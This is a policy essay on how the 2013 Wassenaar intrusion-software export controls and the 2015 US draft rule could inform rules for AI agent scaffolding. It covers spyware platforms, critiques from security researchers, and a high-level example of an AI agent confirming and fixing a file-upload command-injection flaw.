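# Lessons from intrusion-software export controls for regulating AI agent scaffolding

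## Export controls, hacking tools and the parts of an AI agent

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments designed such controls mainly for weapons and for hardware with military uses. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on what to control, extended them to hacking tools after it emerged that Western companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The new wording also covered ordinary security research. The member states amended it in 2016 and 2017, and the United States did not write the amended version into law until 2021.

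Drafting rules for AI agents, which are AI models equipped to carry out tasks in many steps, raises a similar problem, because defenders and attackers can use the same software to find weaknesses. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls directly on two AI models from the developer Anthropic. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it lifted them the same month.

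### From a list entry to a licence

Most export controls start from a list. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List. It covers mostly dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones, and includes more than 3,000 of them, according to *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The list has ten categories, ranging from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each is divided into the same five groups: equipment, testing and production gear, materials, software, and "technology", which here means know-how. An entry's number shows its category and group, so 3A001 is equipment in the electronics category, and entries beginning with 4D are software in the computer category.

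Whether an exporter needs a licence for an item on the list depends on why the government controls the item and where it is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738*, the part of the US regulations on how to read the list, gives the hypothetical example of a shipment to Chad. The item's entry lists national security, nuclear and anti-terrorism reasons for control, but the nuclear reason covers only a variant that this exporter is not selling. A chart of countries has a mark for Chad in the relevant national security column and none in the anti-terrorism column. One mark is enough to require a licence unless a licence exception applies.

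A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence if the transaction meets stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* lists these exceptions. Two are listed in the invented entry. The first covers low-value shipments only up to $5,000, so it does not help here. The second may be available, but the exporter has to check its conditions. If an item needs a licence for several reasons, an exception has to cover all of them.

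The United States can also list items for export control without agreement from other countries. Officials use a reserved series of entry numbers to control items temporarily while they decide on a permanent classification.

End-use controls apply to an item because of what the buyer will do with it or who the buyer is, whether or not the item is on a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security prohibits unauthorised exports to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and it restricts sales to named companies and people. Exporting an office computer to a missile programme can therefore require a licence.

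### Software, know-how and foreign nationals at home

Export controls had to be adapted to cover software, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes two ways they do so. An entry may describe a program directly, by its technical parameters. Or it may cover any software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using another listed item. The second approach depends on whether the makers built the program for that function or it is merely capable of serving it, and governments apply this test with different degrees of strictness. Controls on know-how cover only information "required" for an item to reach the performance or function that put it on the list. Basic scientific research is generally exempt.

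Software can also be exported without a physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. US law deals with this by making the means of transfer irrelevant. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the country "in any manner" is an export. Releasing technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export, even though nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, to a foreign national inside the United States is not a deemed export.

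Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, showing someone controlled material or discussing it with them can count as a release. If a Brazilian engineer reads controlled source code in Boston, that is an export to Brazil, and the employer may need a licence. For a security firm with international staff, this rule can matter more than the one on shipments.

However, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from the US export regulations once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough, as is submitting a manuscript to a journal or an open conference with the intention that it will become public. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, and so do files that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. A government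 can evidently control published code if it specifies the code narrowly. This matters for AI agents because so much of the software around them is public.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

If one country refuses a licence and its neighbour grants it, the control achieves little, so exporting states coordinate. For conventional arms and dual-use items, they do this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the suburb of The Hague where they agreed in 1995 to set it up. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War body with an East-West focus whose members could block one another's exports. Wassenaar members cannot block each other's exports, and the Arrangement targets no particular state. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* lists 42 member states, including the United States, Japan, India, Russia and most of the European Union. China and Israel are not members. The members maintain a Munitions List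 with 22 main entries and a dual-use list with nine categories, and they change both by consensus, usually at a plenary in Vienna each December.

The lists have no legal force of their own. Each government has to write the changes into national law and decides alone whether to grant a given licence. Korzak (2025) notes in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that the Arrangement addresses only the transfer of an item, not its development, production, possession or use.

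How fast a change takes hold varies a good deal. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), from a British campaign group, gives some examples. Israel's law refers to the lists "as periodically updated", so a new item comes under control there at once, although Israel is not a member. South Africa's law at the time pointed to the 2010 edition. The EU enacted the changes of 2010 only in April 2012. It has since become quicker: The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had updated its list to match decisions from 2025. Even automatic adoption may promise more than it delivers, since Korzak describes Israel's controls on intrusion software as less stringent than what the members agreed in 2013. (Intrusion software is the legal term for software made to evade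 monitoring or defeat protections on a device and then take data or alter what the device runs.)

Consensus also gives every member a veto. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, Russia blocked several additions, and by 2025 a growing number of states, along with the EU, had adopted controls that the members had discussed but could not agree on. The updates that the chair singled out in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) covered items such as lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and parachutes. The Arrangement has listed some software, but a CSIS briefing written while Washington was still seeking a deal on chip controls with the Netherlands and Japan described it as a regime "built for the hardware age". The briefing also noted that the regime did not control AI systems that spot security vulnerabilities.

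### Why hacking tools went on the list

The push for export controls came out of the Arab Spring. In 2011 crowds ransacked the headquarters of Egypt's security service, and papers found there suggested that it had bought FinFisher, a spyware package from the British company Gamma International. Gamma denied supplying it, according to The Register's *UK firm denies supplying spyware to Mubarak's secret police* (2011). The next year University of Toronto researchers examined malware aimed at Bahraini dissidents, and Citizen Lab's *From Bahrain With Love* (2012) identified it as probably part of the same package. Korzak names two more companies, Amesys and Hacking Team, whose products were involved in such abuses. Outside regulators could do little about the buyers, which were governments, but the sellers were in countries that already licensed exports, so campaigners asked those countries to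 use their licensing powers. Britain proposed a control on "Advanced Persistent Threat Software". According to Omanovic's *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (2013), this meant malware that lets a government extract data from a device and take control of it. In December 2013 the members added two items to the dual-use list. The one on systems for monitoring internet traffic met little resistance, but the one on intrusion software became controversial. Later evidence about the trade included internal documents, described in The Intercept's *Leaked Files* (2014), showing that FinFisher had helped Bahrain put spyware on 77 computers.

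### What an AI agent is made of

A hypothetical company lets customers upload documents to its website. The site's software inserts each file's name into an operating system command on the server without checking the name, so an outsider can make the server run any command by crafting the right file name. Nobody at the company knows this, but a security engineer there vaguely suspects a problem with the upload feature and asks an AI agent to find the flaw and fix it.

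The model at the centre of the agent cannot do this alone. It consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and it only turns input text into output text, so it cannot open the company's files or run a test. The scaffolding, which is the software around the model, provides these abilities. It assembles a first message from the engineer's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The company in this case uses hosted access and does not have the weights, so the scaffolding sends the message over the internet to the developer's machines and receives the output the same way.

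The model's first output is a request to search the code for everything that handles uploads. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times. The scaffolding acts through tool integrations, which are connections to things outside the model, such as the command line or a database. Eventually the model's output identifies the faulty line and proposes a test, which is to upload a file with a command hidden in its name to a spare copy of the server. The command runs, which confirms the flaw. The agent rewrites the line, uploads the file again, checks that the command no longer runs, and submits the change for the engineer to approve.

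About half of this job is an attack. The booby-trapped file would work just as well against any other company that runs the same program, and no one can tell from the file whether its maker meant to repair the server or steal from it.

| Part | In the example | Usual supplier | Open or proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce each next step from the text so far | An AI developer | Both. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private; Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of theirs |
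| Hosted access | Carries the company's text to the model and the output back | The developer or a cloud company | A proprietary service, though some services run published weights |
| Scaffolding | Holds the instructions, the loop and the record of what the agent has tried | The model's developer, another software company or the user's own programmers | Both. Many agent frameworks, the reusable packages for building scaffolding, are free to download; LangChain is one |
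| Tool integrations | Reach the code search, the command line, the spare server and the system for reviewing changes | Many software makers; the company connects them and sets the permissions | Both, with much of it open source |
| User | Sets the task, grants access and approves the fix | The company that employs the engineer | Does not apply |

These parts differ in how much control anyone keeps over them. Weights are a file, and whoever has a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking its developer. A host can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw a model from everyone at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced one such withdrawal, made that June to comply with an order that barred all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Scaffolding is easier to replace than either weights or a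 host, since a competent programmer can write a simple loop in an afternoon. Most of the tools are older than language models and were built for people, such as the command line, which comes with practically every server.

### The question of where to attach a rule

Existing export law is relevant to several of these parts but fits none of them well. SIPRI thinks a trained model could count as controlled software or controlled technology. But the tests of "specially designed" and "required" suit a model trained for one weapon much better than a general-purpose one that can both repair websites and draft contracts. SIPRI judges that controlling every transfer of such general-purpose models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

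Which part of an AI agent should a rule cover? Scaffolding is closest in structure to what the Wassenaar states controlled in 2013, because their entry applied chiefly to systems that generate, direct or deliver intrusion software. But a framework that anyone can download is the kind of software that the US exclusion for published software leaves uncontrolled. A rule on tools would have to distinguish the agent's command line from the one every system administrator uses. End-use controls could treat an engineer and an intruder differently even though they may be running identical software, but only if someone can tell which is which.

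## What the 2013 intrusion-software entry controlled

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members defined intrusion software and put the equipment and software for handling it, and the know-how for developing it, on the control list. They did not list intrusion software itself. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson partly blames people's poor understanding of the controls on this separation between the definition and the list.

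### The definition

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) defines intrusion software in its glossary, which still used the 2013 wording. A program must meet two criteria to qualify.

One test is that the makers must have specially designed or modified the program to escape "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures" on a computer or other network-capable device, such as a phone or smart meter. Monitoring tools include antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques for making sure that code runs safely, and the definition gives three examples. Data execution prevention stops a processor from running anything stored in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomisation puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker does not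 know where to find them. Sandboxing isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

Under the other test, the program must either extract or modify data, or change the "standard execution path" of another program so that it runs instructions supplied from outside. Spyware that hides from antivirus software and copies its victim's messages passes both tests. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) finds the wording far too broad and points out that firewalls and antivirus products extract data too. Extracting data alone does not make them intrusion software, because a program must also pass the test on defences.

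The crafted file name in the earlier upload-flaw example is harder to classify. It makes a server run an outsider's command, but the server never checks file names, so there may be no countermeasure to defeat. The file also doesn't hide from monitoring tools. The definition could therefore exclude a serious attack but cover a harmless demonstration that gets around memory randomisation. Neither the countermeasure test nor the monitoring test depends on whether the device's owner has agreed.

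The members excluded some kinds of software by name:

- debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and change what it does next
- hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine
- reverse-engineering tools, which help people work out how a finished program functions
- digital rights management software, which restricts copying
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device

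Several of the exempted products would otherwise come close to meeting the definition. Debuggers routinely change a program's execution path, and tracking software on a stolen laptop reports back much as spyware does. Anderson did not expect spyware companies to escape the controls by relabelling their products, since an owner tracking a laptop has no need to hide from antivirus software. The entry had no exclusion for security testing or research. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* noted that it was unclear why the experts had explicitly exempted debuggers but not research products.

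### What the members put on the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records three new entries for intrusion software. In US numbering, 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components, and 4D004 covers software. Both apply to items specially designed or modified for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communication with it. The third entry, 4E001.c, covers technology for developing intrusion software.

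The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Proposes Significant New Export Controls on Cybersecurity*, described the items covered by 4A005 and 4D004 as "command and delivery platforms". A delivery platform generates, directs or delivers intrusion software. The payload is the intrusion software itself, which runs on the target's device.

FinFisher's products show how the two fit together. Anderson used catalogues and manuals to classify each of the company's products, along with those of its competitor Hacking Team. A police officer using FinFisher would work in a program called FinSpy Agent, which lists the targets, displays what the spyware has collected and helps to create and configure new copies. To infect someone, the officer might use FinFly Web, which builds fake web pages, such as one that imitated YouTube and offered a bogus browser plug-in update. The spyware, FinSpy, then sends data to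 a server called FinSpy Master through relay programs that disguise the destination. Anderson put FinSpy Agent, FinFly Web, the relays and the server software under 4D004. FinFly ISP, a device that sits inside an internet provider's network and inserts spyware into files as people download them, came under 4A005.

FinSpy was the only part of this chain that met the definition of intrusion software and the only part not on the control list. FinFisher charged €1,170 or more for each device targeted.

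Existing entries also required a licence for software specially designed to develop or produce a listed platform (4D001.a) and for the know-how required to develop, produce or use one (4E001.a).

A program could also resemble intrusion software and still need no licence. Some automatic updaters bypass protections meant to stop software from installing itself without the user's involvement. The US Commerce Department said that 4D004 covered only software made to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, so it did not describe updaters. Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* quotes this answer and welcomes the result, but calls the reasoning "dicey at best".

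### Why the drafters left the payload alone

Technical and government experts who helped draft and negotiate the controls told Privacy International that a control on malware itself would have made it harder for researchers and antivirus companies to share samples. When an antivirus company finds new spyware on a customer's computer, it may need to send a copy to analysts in several other countries. The exemption for public software would not have helped much, because spyware makers do not publish their products. A control on malware could even have turned a victim who took an infected laptop abroad into an exporter.

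This is a campaign group's account of a private conversation, but the text supports it, since no entry covers finished intrusion software. The choice also suited the trade the members wanted to control, because government spyware was sold with a good deal of equipment and help. Anderson describes a 2010 agreement to install FinFly ISP in Oman that included 45 billable days of network analysis, project management, installation and training, followed by a year of updates. A licensing office is more likely to notice a sale like that than to track a small file that the customer will later copy onto other people's phones.

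### How the technology entry brought research back in

Technology entries usually cover the know-how for other items on the list, but entry 4E001.c covered the know-how for developing intrusion software, which the members had deliberately left off the list. A company could therefore send finished malware abroad without a licence but still need one to send an explanation of how to write it.

The word "development" made this entry broad. Wassenaar uses the term for every stage before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. For a machine tool, that separates development from manufacturing. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, has almost no production stage because it can be reproduced by copying a file, so almost all the skilled work on it counts as development.

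A general note at the front of the list usually limits technology controls to "required" know-how. The neighbouring entry 4E001.a refers to this note, but 4E001.c does not. The US draft rule added the word "required", and EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that the Commerce Department had confirmed that the note applied. This limit may not have narrowed the entry much, because a program counts as intrusion software largely for its ability to get past a defence, and exploit researchers study how to do that.

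US officials read the entry broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the draft rule for bringing the controls into US law, stated that the entry included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Anderson disagreed, arguing that looking for vulnerabilities was different from developing intrusion software. He argued that licensing offices should concentrate on the consulting work that suppliers do before they install a spyware system.

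The Commerce Department then tried to clarify the draft in an FAQ, but EFF found two of the answers hard to reconcile. Officials said that a researcher could send a software company a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw) without a licence, but that information on preparing an exploit for delivery was controlled. A researcher who reports a flaw often has to send both the code and an explanation of how it works.

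### Five items under the original text

The table applies the 2013 wording to five items, on the assumption that each is leaving the country and has not been published.

| Item | Is it intrusion software? | Is it on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| A single exploit | Yes, if its author built it to defeat a protection or escape monitoring | Probably not |
| Malware on a victim's laptop | Yes, if it meets both tests | No |
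| A spyware operator's console | No, it directs intrusion software | Yes, under 4D004 |
| A commercial penetration-testing suite | Some of its contents may be | Often, under 4D004, unless the seller offers it freely to the public |
| An unpublished paper on an exploit technique | No, it is know-how | Probably, under 4E001.c |

The word "delivery" makes it less certain that exploits fell outside 4D004. Ruohonen and Kimppa distinguish an exploit, which breaks into a system, from the malware that an attacker then installs as a payload. On that view, an exploit written to install one company's spyware could count as software for delivering intrusion software, and 4D004 would apply. Anderson rejected this reading, and Privacy International also understood exploits to be outside the control. British officials may have been less sure. According to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software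 export controls*, their 2015 guidance exempted demonstrations that only open the calculator program, which would have been unnecessary if every exploit were plainly outside the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), written for a version of the entry that included the phrase "command and control", later settled the point for US exporters by putting exploits outside 4D004.

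Some malware is both payload and platform, because it infects one machine and then delivers further malware to others. The 2013 text has no rule for such programs. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security treated one as intrusion software, which left it off the list.

The drafters had the operator's console in mind, and it is the easiest of the five to classify. Its only purpose is to run spyware, and its maker sells it to governments with extensive support.

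A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner orders to find its weaknesses. Penetration-testing software may have to deliver and direct real intrusion software, and the US draft rule named such products as covered by the new entries. Under the Wassenaar text, whether a particular product needed a licence could depend on how its maker sold it. The list's general note on software exempts anything in the public domain, as well as products sold from stock to anyone if buyers can install them without substantial help. Anderson concluded that this note exempted Metasploit, a widely used testing tool with an open-source version.

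A paid suite might not qualify for the exemption. Anderson noted that sellers sometimes limit access to testing tools to security professionals to reduce misuse. A company that does this is not selling without restriction, so it could lose the exemption because of its precautions. By Anderson's reading, the same note exempted BlackShades, a $40 spyware program on open sale that attackers linked to governments had used against dissidents. The US draft would have withheld the licence exception for mass-market software from these items.

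Suppose that a security company's employee finds a new way around memory randomisation and writes a paper on it for colleagues abroad. The general note on technology exempts know-how in the public domain, but this paper is not public. The usual exemption for basic scientific research would probably not apply either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* limits it to work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific practical aim, and the paper describes a method for defeating a particular protection. On the US reading, the company would therefore need a licence, although Anderson listed private research on exploitation as outside the control. Under the US exclusion for published material, the author could avoid the licence requirement by submitting the paper to an open conference, even though it would then reach many more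 people.

### The parallel with scaffolding

A spyware console and an AI agent's scaffolding both pass a person's instructions to the component that carries them out, then return the results. In 2013 the members controlled this surrounding software for spyware, but not the component it directs. An equivalent control on AI agents would cover the scaffolding, including the loop, the stored instructions and the connections to tools, but not the model's weights.

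The comparison fails because a model can do more than an exploit. An exploit uses one flaw and stops working on any machine where that flaw has been patched. Leaving single exploits uncontrolled weakened the controls only slightly, because a customer who wanted to keep breaking into updated phones had to go back to a supplier. A model can look for flaws in many programs, write an exploit for one and then write the patch. Exempting the model would exempt the part of the system that can keep producing new exploits.

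The drafters left the payload uncontrolled because malware ends up on victims' devices, where defenders find it and need to share it. That reason does not apply to AI models either, because a model stays on the machines of its developer or whoever is running it. An analyst examining a hacked laptop might find an exploit that a model wrote, but would not normally find the model.

Scaffolding also differs from the platforms the members had in mind. Anderson judged that FinFly ISP could do almost nothing on a network except deliver intrusion software, so "specially designed" described it well. The scaffolding that found the upload flaw could just as easily help an engineer change the colour of a button. The 2013 wording would probably not cover it, though it might cover scaffolding built specifically to write and launch exploits.

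The same wording could cover some models. Entry 4D004 controls software for the "generation" of intrusion software, and a model that its developer trained specifically to write exploits would fit that description fairly well, so it would count as part of the platform. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside the entry, even if it wrote the same exploit.

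## Why the definition caught ordinary security work

Security researchers objected to the 2013 wording well before the United States tried to adopt it. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) wrote a critique in July 2014 and had expanded it with a fourth author by October. In the longer version, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) supported the aim of protecting dissidents from government spyware, but objected that the Arrangement's members had tried to identify spyware by techniques that defensive software also uses.

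### Techniques that attackers and defenders share

Changing a program's "standard execution path", as the definition puts it, is a normal part of programming. The October paper's main example was Detours, a Microsoft code library. Detours rewrites another program's instructions in memory so that when the program calls a particular function, it runs different code instead. Companies use it to monitor and debug software and to fix flaws in running programs. Malware authors use it to attach their own code to other people's programs. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by a similar method when Microsoft offered no firewall of its own.

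The exemption for debuggers does not solve this problem, because it covers whole products. A debugger contains a module that interrupts another program at a chosen point and takes control of it. If a programmer distributes that module alone, without the user interface, a judge might decide that it is not a debugger. Programmers often improve defensive tools by working on such modules, and the members could not have listed every future combination of them.

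These examples prove less than Bratus and colleagues claimed. They wrote that Detours "squarely fits" the definition, but changing an execution path meets only one of its two tests. The other is that the software be designed to get past a device's defences, and Detours is a general-purpose library. They get around this by reading "defeat" to include any patching or similar alteration that works reliably while a countermeasure is switched on, but a licensing officer would not have to read it that way.

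Bratus made a stronger argument the following year in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015). Export lists usually describe what an item can do, so that officials don't have to guess what anyone intends to do with it. The definition of intrusion software depends on intent despite its technical wording, because nobody can tell from a program's code which of its execution paths are "standard". That depends on what the programmers meant, and they often have trouble saying whether a behaviour is a feature or a flaw. In some cases, developers have decided more than 20 years after adding a feature that it was a flaw. In effect, the definition covers whatever makes a program do something its programmers did not intend, which may include a patch written by someone else.

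The countermeasures test narrows the definition less than it seems to. Modern systems have memory randomisation and similar protections, so researchers concentrate on attacks that can get past them. Criminals use protections too. In a comment to the Commerce Department, Bratus (2015) described a tool that Cisco had released for victims of TeslaCrypt, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment. The tool exploited a flaw in TeslaCrypt to recover the key. Bratus considered it a classic exploit that met every part of the definition, although its purpose was to restore victims' files.

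The October paper proposed replacing "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning software designed to send out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the computer. This definition would cover spyware, which has to send its findings to someone, and would add a test of consent that the 2013 wording lacked. But it would miss sabotage software, which need not send anything. If the members had put exfiltration software itself on the list, they would also have brought back the problem of victims who carry infected laptops across borders.

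### Four ordinary jobs

The control list covered tools and know-how related to intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself, so the broad definition caused harm by widening those entries. Much of security work consists of building such tools and explaining how attacks work.

Iván Arce, a co-founder of the testing company Core Security Technologies, gave Bratus an example from penetration testing. A US company has bought CANVAS, a commercial testing suite. Someone discloses a new flaw, and an administrator at a foreign subsidiary wants to know whether attackers could exploit it on any of her 3,000 devices. Headquarters could apply for a licence to send her CANVAS, but criminals might start using the flaw while she waits. Headquarters could instead run the test from the United States, but it would probably have to relax some of the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic through,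 and might still need a licence. The Commerce Department confirmed that its draft rule had no exception for transfers within a company.

Some defenders also write software that produces exploits automatically. Large programs contain many bugs, most of them useless to an attacker, and developers need to know which to fix first. An exploit generator searches for a bug and tries to write a working attack on it. If it succeeds, the developers know the bug is dangerous. Bratus told Engadget that exploits are "proofs of vulnerabilities" (*Weaponizing code*, 2015).

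Entry 4D004 covered software specially designed for the "generation" of intrusion software, which describes many exploit generators almost exactly. The exemption for public software often would not apply, because companies tend to share this research with universities only under confidentiality agreements. The AI agent that wrote a malicious file to confirm the upload flaw, then repaired the code, was doing similar work. A rule on agents that used the word "generation" could therefore cover agents that companies use to repair their own software.

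Exploit generators can also show software companies that a threat is real. In return-oriented programming, an attacker strings together fragments of code already in the target program instead of introducing new code. The designers of early defences did not allow for attackers automating the search for these fragments. Bratus and colleagues recalled that experienced researchers expected this automation, but software companies could not properly test their defences until someone built a program that automated the search.

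Live patching is a less convincing example. Some servers must run continuously, so administrators patch them without shutting them down. Because of memory randomisation, the patching software has to scan memory to find the faulty code, which arguably defeats a protective countermeasure. The patch then changes the program's execution path. Bratus also mentioned power utilities' control systems, which can stay in use for 20 years or more. When the original maker stops supporting one, another company may have to supply the patches, using tools that get past any protections against tampering.

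The Commerce Department's answer on automatic updaters was based partly on the view that they interact with a computer's protections without "defeating" them. Bratus replied that this reasoning did not fit patching tools from outside companies. Officials could probably have stretched it to cover those tools, since nobody wanted to require licenses for repairs, but they would have been relying on the owner's consent to the patch, which was not part of the definition.

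Sharing an unpublished flaw across a border caused more trouble. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in an industrial controller made by a German company. The US draft let her send the exploit freely, but she might need a licence to send her explanation unless she meant it to become public. If the controller is hard to patch, neither she nor the manufacturer will want the explanation published. Without it, the manufacturer has to work out the method from the exploit's code, and may block only that exploit and leave the underlying weakness in place.

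The same entry could apply to conversations between people in the same building. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and his research on electricity-grid devices depended on confidentiality agreements. Discussing unpublished exploitation methods with those students could have counted as a deemed export. Security conference speakers faced a similar difficulty with their paid training courses because they usually kept the detailed material private.

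### The US proposal of May 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft rule on 20 May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada. The only licence exception was for certain exports to the US government or on its behalf. The Bureau justified withholding the mass-market exception by noting that many of these products were already ineligible for it because they contained encryption.

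Officials promised to look favourably on some applications, including those to export to US companies and their subsidiaries in most countries, to business partners in selected countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They would decide other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

The Bureau would by default deny a licence for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides inside an operating system and changes how it behaves. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Applicants had to explain how their product excluded both functions or state that it included them. They also had to hand over the source code for the controlled functions if officials asked.

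This policy particularly threatened companies that sold penetration-testing tools, since a tool that can run any exploit can also run a new one. The Commerce Department tried to limit the policy in its FAQ, explaining that it would presume a product to be offensive if the product incorporated a rootkit or zero-day exploit or was specially programmed to deliver one. Bratus replied that antivirus companies, including Kaspersky, had used rootkit techniques in their own products. He also pointed out that whether something is a "zero-day" depends on who already knows about it. Academic researchers look for attacks nobody has described before, so in that sense most of their publishable results are zero-days.

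The Bureau admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have. It expected to issue broad licences to make up for the missing exceptions. Although the law did not require it to invite comments, it asked companies how many more applications they would have to file and whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

It received almost 300. In *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Bureau summarised the main complaints:

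- The entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items that governments wanted to control.
- The rule placed a heavy and unnecessary licensing burden on legitimate transactions.
- The control on know-how for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research.

Google predicted that the proposed rule would have "a significant negative impact on the open security research community", in a statement quoted by the law firm Arent Fox in *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. Synack, a security company that worked with researchers in 35 countries, said in eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* that such a rule would make its business untenable.

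These companies had money at stake, but some supporters of export controls on spyware also wanted the draft changed. Anderson, EFF, Human Rights Watch and three other organisations submitted joint *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015). They asked the Bureau to restore the mass-market exception and to issue broad authorisations for penetration-testing products going to non-government users. They also asked it to control know-how only when it was transferred to governments or for military or police purposes. The US government eventually decided that amending its own draft would not be enough and sought to renegotiate the text with the other Wassenaar members.

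### The case for a narrower reading

Privacy International thought many critics had misread the rule. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), it reported assurances from US officials that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. For example, a researcher could present an exploit at a conference in Germany without applying for a licence. People involved in the Wassenaar negotiations told Just Security that the members had meant to curb the trade in surveillance systems, not control exploits.

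Britain had proposed the control and had been applying it since the start of 2015. British officials told Privacy International that they did not require licences for zero-day exploits, vulnerability reports or software for jailbreaking phones (removing the manufacturer's restrictions). They relied on the words "specially designed", reasoning that an exploit might be useful to a spyware operator even if its author had not designed it for one.

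This is a good argument about finished exploits, which were not on the list, but it is weaker for unpublished know-how, as Privacy International conceded in its comment on the US draft. It accepted that someone who drew up a plan for developing an exploit that met the definition, and sent it to a foreign company, would need a licence, as would a company that charged foreigners for training in how to develop one. It also considered the exemption for public material inadequate, because much security research never becomes public, and asked for clearer protection for researchers in both the Wassenaar text and the US rule.

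The American assurances were also inconsistent. Randy Wheeler, the official responsible for the draft, said on a conference call that the rule did not control vulnerability research but would cover software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale. EFF (2015) objected that researchers use the same tools to write academic demonstrations, which differ from those exploits only in not being for sale.

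British practice also looked less permissive once the government published guidance later in 2015. The guidance kept the exemption for mass-market software, but Tom Cross, a security company's chief technology officer, told iTnews that it controlled other penetration-testing tools, even when a company sent them to its own foreign offices. By his reading, it also controlled research that explained how to defeat a countermeasure and run outside instructions. Cross objected to the exemption for demonstrations that open the calculator, because opening it also requires running outside instructions. Officials had evidently exempted a harmless case, even though the definition gave them no basis for treating it differently.

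### How much of the trouble was American

According to Defense Daily, four members of Congress, two from each party, told the Commerce Department that the agreed definition was "quite broad" and that the US draft made the problem worse by misjudging the line between offensive and defensive tools. The four jobs described above help show which problems came from the definition and which came from the draft.

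| Job | Under the 2013 Wassenaar wording | What the US draft changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a paid penetration-testing suite abroad | Often needs a licence, unless the product is on unrestricted general sale | Needs a licence even if it is on general sale; officials would probably refuse one if it supports zero-day exploits |
| Sharing an unpublished exploit generator | Needs a licence if its makers specially designed it to produce intrusion software | Officials would probably refuse a licence if it can produce zero-day exploits |
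| Supplying a tool for live patching | Probably needs no licence, but the wording leaves some doubt | Little, since officials did not regard automatic updaters as covered |
| Explaining an unpublished exploit to a foreign manufacturer | Probably needs a licence | Needs a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions |

The US version did the most additional damage to penetration testing. British officials had told Privacy International that almost all testing software was open source or on sale without restriction, so they expected the general note on software to exempt it. The US draft kept the exemption for published software but dropped the one for products on general sale. The joint comment by Anderson and the other groups called this a unilateral control because foreign competitors would still have the exemption. The US also chose to add the presumption of denial.

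Removing these additions would have made the rule much less severe, but it would not have solved the problems with exploit generators and unpublished explanations. Those problems came from the words "generation" and "development" in the Wassenaar text. Britain kept the mass-market exemption and, on Cross's reading, still controlled explanations of exploits. Most of the scope problem therefore came from the Wassenaar text. The Commerce Department could have restored the mass-market exemption and dropped the presumption of denial on its own authority, but narrowing the entries themselves would have meant departing from a list the United States had agreed to implement.

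## Evidence that defensive research was chilled

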